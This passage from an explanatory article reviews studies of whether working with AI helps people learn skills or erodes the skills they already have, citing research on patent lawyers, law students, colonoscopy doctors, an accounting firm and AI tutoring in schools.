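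AI raised the quality of the work by about a third of a standard deviation, and junior lawyers gained the most. When the lawyers later worked without AI, the seniors did better, by 0.45 standard deviations. Seniors already know what a good patent looks like, so they may be better able to tell which of the AI's ideas are worth remembering. If so, junior lawyers learn less from working with AI than seniors do, even though they have more to learn.

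Novices may keep some of what they gain from AI. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had law students use AI to summarise legal materials and then apply the rules without it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the researchers expected the students to struggle, but those who had used AI did better. The AI had apparently helped them understand the rules. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work and that the effects of relying on AI for longer are unknown.

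Brosch and colleagues also cite research on customer support agents, who kept their higher productivity when the AI advising them went down. These agents answer similar questions many times a day and may learn a good reply by seeing it repeatedly, whereas patent lawyers rarely work on the same invention twice.

### Skills people already had

There is much less research on whether experts lose skills, although many fear it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

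The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced an AI system to detect polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

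These doctors already knew how to find adenomas, so the drop would be deskilling if the AI caused it. That isn't certain, because the study compared different patients at different times, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Liu and colleagues therefore class the study as correlational.

The system marked suspicious spots on the video without explaining why, so we can't tell from this study whether explanations would have preserved the doctors' skills. Doctors who come to rely on the markers may search the rest of the picture less carefully, and an explanation of the marked spot probably wouldn't prevent that.

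Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a more complete loss at an accounting firm. For years, staff had relied on software that automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using it, they could no longer do the work properly themselves. The loss had gone largely unnoticed while the software was running because the accounts were still being completed.

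This is one firm with no comparison group, and the software was much older technology than a chatbot. Over several years, a firm also hires people who have never done the job by hand, so some of the apparent loss may come from employees who never had the skill. But the case shows that a loss of skill can go unnoticed for a long time when nobody tests people without the tool.

### Fifty-two studies, few of them long

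Research on AI in education is growing quickly, but most of it can't show how AI affects learning. By the end of June 2026, the Stanford collection contained 1,686 papers, and Walker and colleagues identified only 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the findings in Education Week and described them in a subheading as not "clear-cut".

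Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand material than when they had it produce work for them, but neither use had consistent effects. In one of the larger trials, by Oreopoulos and others, 6,997 American pupils practised maths with or without an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. Pupils with the tutor completed fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test.

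The economist David Deming, who had been pessimistic about AI in classrooms, reads the evidence more favourably. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) counts 49 broadly positive results, 16 mixed or null ones and 10 negative ones among 75 studies. His list also covers AI for feedback and for writing, so the 49 aren't all studies in which people could do more unaided. He too concludes that AI helps people who do their own thinking first.

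A count of positive results in this field needs to be read with caution. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 analyses that pooled earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 favoured AI, but the audit found serious flaws in this research.

Few studies cover long periods, and those that do measure different things. Some test people long after a brief use of AI. Barcaui had 85 Brazilian students prepare a presentation with ChatGPT or with ordinary resources, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users did worse, but they had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others, which may account for much of the gap. In Contractor and Reyes's study of 211 American students learning about a technical topic, by contrast, those who used AI knew more both immediately and a week later. Their gains lasted better if they had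 used it mainly for explanations, though the students had chosen how to use it.

Other studies follow people who use AI for months. Chung and others taught Python to 770 Taiwanese high school students for five months and then tested them without help. But every student had the same AI tutor, and the groups differed only in how the program ordered their exercises. In a semester-long study, Chen and others gave some American university students AI feedback on their mathematical proofs. Their homework improved, but their results on exams taken without AI did not.

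Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI can produce long-term gains in learning. There is even less evidence about explanations. None of the studies in their review spent several months giving one group a model's answers and another group the same answers with reasons, then tested both without the model. The three-month trial with patent lawyers is closer to professional work, but it compared having AI with not having it. Nobody has yet measured whether radiologists who read a model's reasons every working day for a year end up better at reading scans alone than those who see only its diagnoses.
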